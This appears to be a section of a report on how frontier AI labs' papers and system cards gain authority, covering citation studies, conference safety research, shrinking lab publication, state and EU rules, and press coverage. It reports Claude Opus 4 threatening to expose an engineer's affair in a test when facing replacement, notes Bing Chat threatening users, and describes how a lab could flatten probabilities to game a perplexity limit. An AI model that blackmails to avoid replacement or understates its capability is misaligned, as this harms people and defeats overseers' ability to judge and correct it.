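To compare the frontier labs with universities, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They used a keyword search and then an OpenAI language model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Most of the records came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, but it held nothing by Anthropic, so the team gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies'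 websites.

Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies wrote 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, and the universities wrote 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, an average of 22. The companies had about 30% of the papers and 60% of the citations.

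Google accounts for much of that total. Its 969 papers had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. The other four companies had about 50,000 citations, fewer than the six universities combined, but from only about 560 papers, so their combined average was higher than Google's. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, Meta 196 and Anthropic 131. Microsoft averaged only 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30, so being a large company with plenty of computing power was evidently not enough to make a lab's papers widely cited.

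Averages can mislead here, because a handful of papers collect most of the citations. Strauss and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance that a paper is among the 1% most cited, using a logistic regression:

log-odds(top 1%) = β₀ + β(topic) + γ(institution) + δ(topic × institution)

The institution term compares companies with universities, and the last term lets the gap between them vary by topic. A university paper had a chance of 1–2% or less, compared with around 9% for a company paper, which the team describes as 4.5 times the odds. So the companies' advantage doesn't come merely from working on popular topics. But the equation doesn't account for a paper's age, its number of authors or the fame of the product it describes. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and a paper about the model behind ChatGPT would have drawn attention wherever its authors worked.

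The pattern is similar in safety research. With credit for joint papers divided, the companies wrote 255 safety and reliability papers and the universities wrote 438. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more safety citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind also wrote more safety papers than any of them. The companies' citation lead came from research on alignment and testing, mostly on models before release. Universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

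Neither group paid much attention to what happens after a model is released. Only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to publish research on harm their own products cause, and that outsiders lack the usage data to do that research. Someone who learned about AI risk from the most-cited papers would therefore know much more about how models behave in tests than about how they affect the people who use them.

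These figures include research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but leave out system cards, which is their most important limit. The labs' citation lead is therefore for their research. A reader may trust a system card because the same company wrote admired papers, but the count doesn't measure how often that happens.

Other gaps in the dataset lower the totals for both OpenAI and the universities. OpenAI's most famous alignment paper, on a model called InstructGPT, had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset included only an early version, listed with no citations. Including those citations would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000. The study covers only six universities, all in the United States. It omits Toronto and Montreal, where Hinton and Bengio made their names, as well as Oxford and every university in China. The companies' total is therefore higher than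 that of these six universities, but not necessarily that of academia as a whole. The comparison also stops in March 2025, before any of today's frontier models existed.

### Safety papers at refereed conferences

Refereed conferences have meanwhile accepted far more safety research than they used to. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three language processing, and three ethics and society. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size, but safety papers also grew as a share of all accepted papers, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580.

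Silva and Oduro used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all the papers, then classify the likely ones more closely. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition and classed 2,874 of 6,442 papers as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics. When Silva and Oduro repeated part of their work with a second model, the two models' answers differed in about 15% of decisions on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. A human check mostly favoured the first model's answers. Errors of that size would change the exact counts but could hardly produce a 38-fold rise.

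The growth is very uneven across subjects. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, and only one of those 28 is about biological risk. Much of a lab's case that a model is safe to release rests on these four subjects. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below its Critical level in biology, the company had very little conference literature to compare its tests with.

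The classification gave each paper only one main topic, so some relevant work was probably classified under red-teaming. Biosecurity specialists may also prefer to publish in journals. Silva and Oduro were looking for a different gap, the neglect of racial harm, and found that none of the safety papers named Black communities.

The main results sort papers by topic and conference, not by the authors' employers, so the rise from 34 to 1,282 includes company papers and doesn't show that academia is taking over the subject. Other studies give only hints about who the authors are. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers at two leading AI conferences peaked around 2020 and that their first authors mostly worked at universities. In Aitken and colleagues' sample from EMNLP, one of the ten conferences, nearly half the papers had company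 authors. Together with the figures from Strauss and colleagues, these findings make it likely that universities wrote most of the new safety papers and that companies contributed to many of them.

Some of the growth may also reflect a change in where people send their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, could not assemble a representative collection of safety research from conferences alone, because no refereed conference was devoted only to AI safety and researchers often released new work as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added papers from 35 labs and individual researchers. If researchers who once stopped at a blog post now also submit to NeurIPS, the conference count rises even if the amount of research does not. More of the research would still be refereed, as the argument that authority passed to academia assumes.

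### Which landmark papers had referees

Labs submit some of their papers to peer review. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer was peer reviewed, as were OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and two of its papers on training with human feedback. *Learning to Summarize* trained a model to write summaries that people preferred, and the InstructGPT paper extended the method to following instructions in general. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, in which a model learns to be harmless by judging its own answers against written principles, remained a preprint, but Anthropic submitted its study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, posted a report on its reasoning model R1 and then put a version of it through peer review at *Nature*.

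| Paper | Lab | First public | Refereed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper | Google | 2017 | NeurIPS 2017 |
| GPT-3 paper | OpenAI | 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 |
| *Learning to Summarize* | OpenAI | 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 |
| InstructGPT paper | OpenAI | 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 |
| *Constitutional AI* | Anthropic | 2022 | None known |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | OpenAI | 2023 | None known |
| Sycophancy paper | Anthropic | 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
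| DeepSeek-R1 report | DeepSeek | 2025 | *Nature*, 2025 |

Eight famous papers are not a fair sample, but the two GPT papers show a change in OpenAI's practice. OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper for peer review and disclosed the model's size and the make-up of its training data. Three years later it did neither for GPT-4. The quality or importance of the work does not explain which papers were peer reviewed, since the unrefereed *Constitutional AI* influenced the field about as much as many refereed papers. Labs still seem willing to submit papers about methods or general findings, but much less willing to submit the document that describes their newest product.

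Even when work was peer reviewed, people had often accepted it before the review. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, months before NeurIPS accepted the paper. The referees may have improved the paper but had no say in whether people used the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had a refereed article by September, so review after release is practical.

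### Labs are publishing less

Large technology companies used to attract academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor reported that the success of ChatGPT had changed this, and that top AI firms were asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research.

The most detailed account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the same report, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing,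 and one researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today.

A six-month delay slows other researchers, but selective publication also distorts what they read. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If the researchers are right, the published papers make Google's models look better than they are. Withholding the work on OpenAI may matter even more, because few organisations other than rival labs have the skill and computing power to contradict a lab's claims. Readers lose that check if the labs keep quiet about each other.

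The accounts from Google DeepMind's staff are better evidence of a change in policy than publication counts are. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind, but it also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no models to protect. The fall at the universities may be partly due to gaps in the database, since the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023.

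DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have led some staff to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that the lab's losses to rivals coincided with the rules, and that researchers at Zeki, which compiled the figures, think the rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions. However, 60% of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, rather than to universities where they could publish whatever they liked.

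Researchers have long moved from universities to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. It compared very highly cited researchers about five years into their careers with ten-year veterans whose citations were average. The younger group's chance of leaving for a company within a year was 100 times as high, so universities tend to lose people just as their work becomes influential. According to Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski now wants to encourage academics to publish more open research because frontier companies are publishing less of it.

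AI start-ups publish little research. In July 2026, Celina Zhao of *Science* described a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues. Ioannidis had been the first to publicly question why Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, had no peer-reviewed studies. The preprint identified 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point since 1998. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with an employee as first or last author. All 317 together accounted for 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025.

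OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in that dataset. It employed about 4,500 people, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more of the papers counted. The companies published very little in the scientific literature, though two-thirds of their 2,077 publications were peer reviewed. The team did not count blog posts or technical reports, and its focus on private start-ups leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

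Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Zhao that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for others to verify its work. The labs have also become less open by that standard. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable models are the least transparent, and developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. The report adds that frontier labs have stopped disclosing how many parameters their models have, although outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training.

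### Why a citation is not belief

A researcher who builds on a company's model has to cite the company, whether or not they trust its claims. Most of the citations that Aitken and colleagues recorded are of this kind, and they show that academics depend on industry for their tools. Critics also cite the work they criticise, so a paper that quotes GPT-4's exam results and a paper that objects to the missing training data each add one to the same citation count.

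Citation counts can also miss people who believe a lab's claims, such as an official who accepts a system card's assurance about biological weapons but may never write a paper. The section on how governments use lab reports covers the documents officials do write. The companies' lead in safety citations is therefore good evidence that other researchers use the labs' methods and respond to their ideas, but weak evidence that those researchers accept the labs' word about the risk from a particular model.

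When researchers claim a new best score on a benchmark, they often copy the previous record from someone else's paper instead of running the earlier system again, so they rely on a number they haven't checked. Aitken and colleagues found that most of the 2022 records in their sample came from industry, and that a quarter of the papers with a company author had no public code, compared with 6% of those by academics alone. Some researchers were therefore comparing their results with company figures that they could not easily have checked.

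## How governments, scientific assessments and the press use lab reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the best-known scientific assessment of AI risk, draws heavily on lab reports. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. This second edition came out on 3 February 2026, with 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary of the same title by the think tank BISI.

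Governments present the International AI Safety Report as science. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says independent experts wrote it to give policymakers scientific information. One speaker quoted in AAP's launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, calls the report a "strong scientific evidence-base" for making the right decisions.

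The assessment went through review, but not journal peer review. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then commented on a full draft, and the writers made the changes they thought appropriate. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the labs commented on a document that uses their own reports as evidence.

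### Company sources in the reference list

Bengio and colleagues mark a source with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors work at one. This is more disclosure than most academic papers offer, and it lets readers who know what the asterisk means see which sentences rely on a lab.

The writers applied the rule unevenly. The transformer paper, the InstructGPT paper and two papers on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have no asterisk, although company staff wrote most or all of each. All four had passed peer review. The writers seem to have starred company work mainly when it appeared outside journals and conferences, so the asterisks understate how much of the evidence comes from companies.

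The section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 sources:

| Kind of source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starred company sources | 18 | 22% |
| Other preprints | 17 | 21% |
| Journal and conference items | 32 | 40% |
| Other, such as think-tank reports, books and official pages | 14 | 17% |

At most about two-fifths of the sources were peer reviewed, and probably fewer, because several of the journal items are news stories or commentary. Two of the unstarred journal papers are by Google DeepMind, and counting them as company sources raises the companies' share to about a quarter.

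A count like this gives a passing reference the same weight as a main piece of evidence. The assessment cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 eight times in that one section. It also relies entirely on starred sources for one of its headline findings, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

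Sometimes the wording makes clear where a claim comes from, but elsewhere only the asterisk on the citation does. In the section on cyberattacks, for example, the writers say that AI developers increasingly report attackers using their models, and they cite five starred sources.

### One claim traced to a system card

According to the section on biological risk, AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help in a recent "real-world uplift study" with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who have only, say, the internet. The claim matters because the two earlier studies the section cites, from the think tank RAND and from OpenAI, had found little or no effect. The sentence making the claim does not name who ran the new study and has a single reference, number 33, marked with an asterisk.

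Reference 33 is the Claude Opus 4 card, where Anthropic described the trial under the heading "Bioweapons acquisition uplift trial". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the method. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that the people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

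This is a sensible design. Anthropic argues that quiz scores give too little information about danger, and that the right comparison is with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Using Deloitte as grader also meant that Anthropic left some of the judgement to an outside firm. But the groups were very small, and the participants were paid contractors, not would-be attackers, who only wrote plans. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic concluded from its biological testing that both models still made mistakes serious enough to stop many would-be attackers from succeeding.

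Bengio and colleagues warn that the earlier studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. They do not attach that warning to Anthropic's trial, although its groups were smaller than those in OpenAI's earlier study of 100 participants. A few paragraphs later, they call for larger studies to confirm the newer results. The newer model was much stronger, so a larger effect is quite plausible. Still, a minister who reads that a real-world study found substantial uplift is relying on one company's experiment with a few dozen people at most, and would have to look up an endnote to learn that.

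The writers had few alternatives. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Legal limits on weapons research deter many outsiders from running such trials.

Other documents then build on the same material. Epoch AI, an independent research group, took some of the data for a chart of biology benchmarks from the Claude Opus 4 card. A November 2026 survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, cites the international assessment next to a report from a new UN scientific panel. Hardwig's account of chains of trust implies that such repetition gives a claim no more support than it had in the first source, though a reader who finds similar statements in three such places may think that three groups have checked them.

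The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) introduced it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel notes that the companies building AI still run many of the safety assessments, and it calls for stronger independent evaluation.

### Laws that require lab reports

Several governments now require lab reports as well as citing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to do so. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, that summarises their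 risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

No California official has to approve the documents or repeat the tests. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why. They must disclose whether outsiders tested a model, but the law doesn't require outside testing.

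SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a lab that hid a bad result would risk a fine, while one that interpreted an ambiguous result favorably probably would not. By deterring fraud, the law should make the false "low risk" claims in the earlier calculation somewhat less likely, but it does little about optimism or weak tests. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the law's revenue threshold, and the largest labs earn many times that threshold.

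Another weakness of the duty to follow one's own framework is that the company writes the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most companies leave serious steps like pausing development open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

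Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a framework combining the best practices found across the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. Vague wording is the main obstacle to enforcement, since a company that promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

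New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for the developers it covers, again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess these developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

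Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Its law, SB 315, resembles theirs and takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that a company ran the tests in its framework, they won't address a referee's question of whether those tests could have detected the danger.

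### The European approach

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code includes a form on which the company records the model's size, the computing power and energy used to train it, the training process and the origins of the data. The company keeps the form up to date and gives the relevant parts to the EU's AI Office on request, and other parts to businesses that build on the model. The code encourages publication but does not require it. European officials can therefore obtain the facts that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, but researchers and the public still cannot.

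For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The AI Office can demand more information and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European rules give officials much more power to check a lab's claims than the California law does, but outsiders will have to trust officials to use it.

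### Auditors under the White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

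Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should audit against. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, as listed companies do with financial auditors. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences, and no comparable rules exist yet for AI. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that broke its promise would mainly damage its reputation and its dealings with the government.

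### A capability limit the labs would measure

OpenAI's leaders have proposed giving a lab's own measurements still more weight. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

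To calculate perplexity, a lab runs the model through a text and records the probability p that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. For N pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

If the model gave every correct piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4 is the logarithm of perplexity when both are measured in the same units.

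The measure is attractive because it is a single number, it improves fairly smoothly as labs train larger models, and a lab can calculate it early in training. But it depends on the choice of text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so labs would have to agree on both. Outsiders can't check the figure without the model's probabilities, which only the lab has if the model is unreleased.

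Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

A lab could game a capability limit based on perplexity by flattening its model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8, and the lab reduces this to 0.5 while keeping the word ranked first. Perplexity on that word would rise from 1.25 to 2, so the model would appear weaker even though its preferred answer was the same. Labs usually want high scores on capability tests, and rivals and customers watch for exaggeration. Under a capability limit, labs would want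 to look weaker, and few people outside them have practice in detecting understated capability.

In the international assessment, Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers, which supports Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. These methods can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The same trend has weakened rules based on the computing power used in training. A perplexity limit would probably fail in a similar way, because developers would shift their effort to whatever it didn't measure.

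### System cards in the news

Reporters treat the release of a system card as news. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the model's system card described a test in which it acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair.

News outlets differed in how clearly they credited the finding. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, reads like an account of a real crime. The article's opening sentence attributes the behaviour to "tests" without naming the tester, and the next paragraph refers to extensive internal testing. The Stack, covering the same release, attributed the findings on both blackmail and biological weapons to Anthropic by name. On 24 May, Fortune (2025) also attributed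 statements to the company, reporting Anthropic's assurance that one problem had largely gone away once it restored a training dataset it had accidentally left out.

A careful reader of any of the three articles could work out that Anthropic had tested its own model, but someone who saw only The Decoder's headline would not know there had been a test. Naming the company is a modest safeguard, because it tells readers who made the claim but doesn't verify it. Fortune's readers had only Anthropic's word that the problem was largely solved.

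Three articles about one system card are a small sample, and reporters could be expected to repeat the blackmail finding because it was unflattering. A harder test of the labs' authority would be whether newspapers repeat reassuring results as readily, but this is difficult to observe because models that behave well in tests seldom make headlines.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Politicians and researchers have called for AI policy to rest on evidence. The principle is hard to oppose, but who produces the evidence can be a reason for concern. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, trace the demand through the debate over SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. Members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and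 called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen academics similarly argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased before it reaches a policymaker. Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they cannot observe disasters that have not yet happened. A regulator who waits for strong evidence therefore lets the regulated companies influence when it arrives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

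They also point out that five of the seventeen academics had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Its authors later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Bengio and colleagues, who call the problem an "evidence dilemma", warn that acting too soon can also do harm by entrenching measures that do not work. Their team included people from both sides, among them Casper and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of *A Path*.

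The best reason to rely on company evidence is that nobody else has it. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. They have stronger models than they release, and training a comparable one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If Bengio and colleagues had removed every starred source, they would have lost Anthropic's uplift trial and kept RAND's earlier study, which found no significant effect. The assessment would have been more independent, but also more out of date and, in this case, more reassuring.

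That example complicates the comparison with tobacco, because the company's evidence made the danger look greater. The underlying worry remains, though, because Anthropic chose whether to run the trial and whether to publish it. If it had done neither, governments would not have known what they were missing.

Casper and colleagues accept that companies hold the data and conclude that regulation should first aim to obtain it. They distinguish process rules, which make companies investigate, document and disclose, from limits on what companies may build. A government needs less proof of danger to justify process rules, because they produce the evidence that would justify or rule out limits. The paper lists 15 process goals and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all have substantial room to adopt more of them.

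SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, is mostly a disclosure law. It requires companies to publish their assessments and penalizes them for lying, but lets them decide which experiments to run. A lab that never runs an uplift trial therefore has no result to disclose, and it hasn't lied by not reporting one.

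## What experiments and surveys show about peer review and prestige

Readers of an unrefereed system card lose whatever referees would have caught or improved, and how much that is depends on how well refereeing works. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice had two separate committees judge the same papers.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 170 of their 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two groups. Each group judged those papers independently. The 2021 chairs ran a larger version with a tenth of their 9,122 submissions. They didn't tell the committees that a second copy of each paper existed, and they asked authors to answer the two sets of reviews separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference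 Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
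| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than a lottery with the same acceptance rate, but not by much. In 2021, each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted and 15% of those the other rejected. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but weaker than the prestige of a NeurIPS paper suggests. Growth in submissions doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement, since submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments without a clear change in how often the committees disagreed.

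Greater selectivity would not have made the committees agree more. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks and "spotlights", and in 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with only three papers chosen by both.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave paper i as

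y(i,j) = f(i) + b(j) + ε(i,j),

where f is the quality that all reviewers perceive, b is how generous that reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's own view of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. After correcting for generosity, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, better scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants lab reports refereed, because the referees' main job would be to catch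 bad claims, not to judge whether the topic is interesting.

The experiments provide less evidence about how well reviewers catch errors. In 2021 the chairs accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either wanted to accept it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers because of such flaws, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A single round of review therefore lets some serious errors through, and nobody knows how many errors both committees missed.

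### Errors that authors fix themselves

Both experiments compared one committee with another and neither included unreviewed papers, so they couldn't measure how many mistakes authors correct because they expect a referee to read the paper, or how much papers improve in response to comments. Peer review could improve every paper even if acceptance were almost random. In 50 cases in 2021, authors replied only to the committee that had given them the higher scores, which may have increased the disagreement between the two committees.

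Recent trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool, an AI tool that sends authors private comments on a manuscript before submission, give some idea of how much there is to fix. When ICLR (2026) announced that its own authors could use the tool, it gave results from an earlier trial at ICML. Of the survey respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said its comments had prompted them to run new experiments. Authors who found the tool useful were probably more likely to answer, and Google was a partner in the programme. Even so, many papers evidently had gaps that their authors would fix once they knew about them.

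Labs' internal reviewers can do some of this work, though OpenAI's late correction of the Astra card's health scores suggests they don't catch everything. An outside referee might also have missed that mistake.

### Reviewers who can see the author's name

NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but readers of a system card always know which company wrote it. Several experiments have measured how knowing who wrote something changes people's judgement of it.

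*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If a reviewer who couldn't see them had a 40% chance of favouring a paper, those multipliers would raise the chance to about 52%, 51% and 58% respectively. The three estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence.

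The true multipliers could be smaller than the experiment found, because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions, so they may have ended up with papers they already liked. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that bidding with names visible and the usual way of assigning reviewers can each raise the chance that a test finds bias where none exists. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, so they had no obvious interest in finding that reviewers go easy on large companies.

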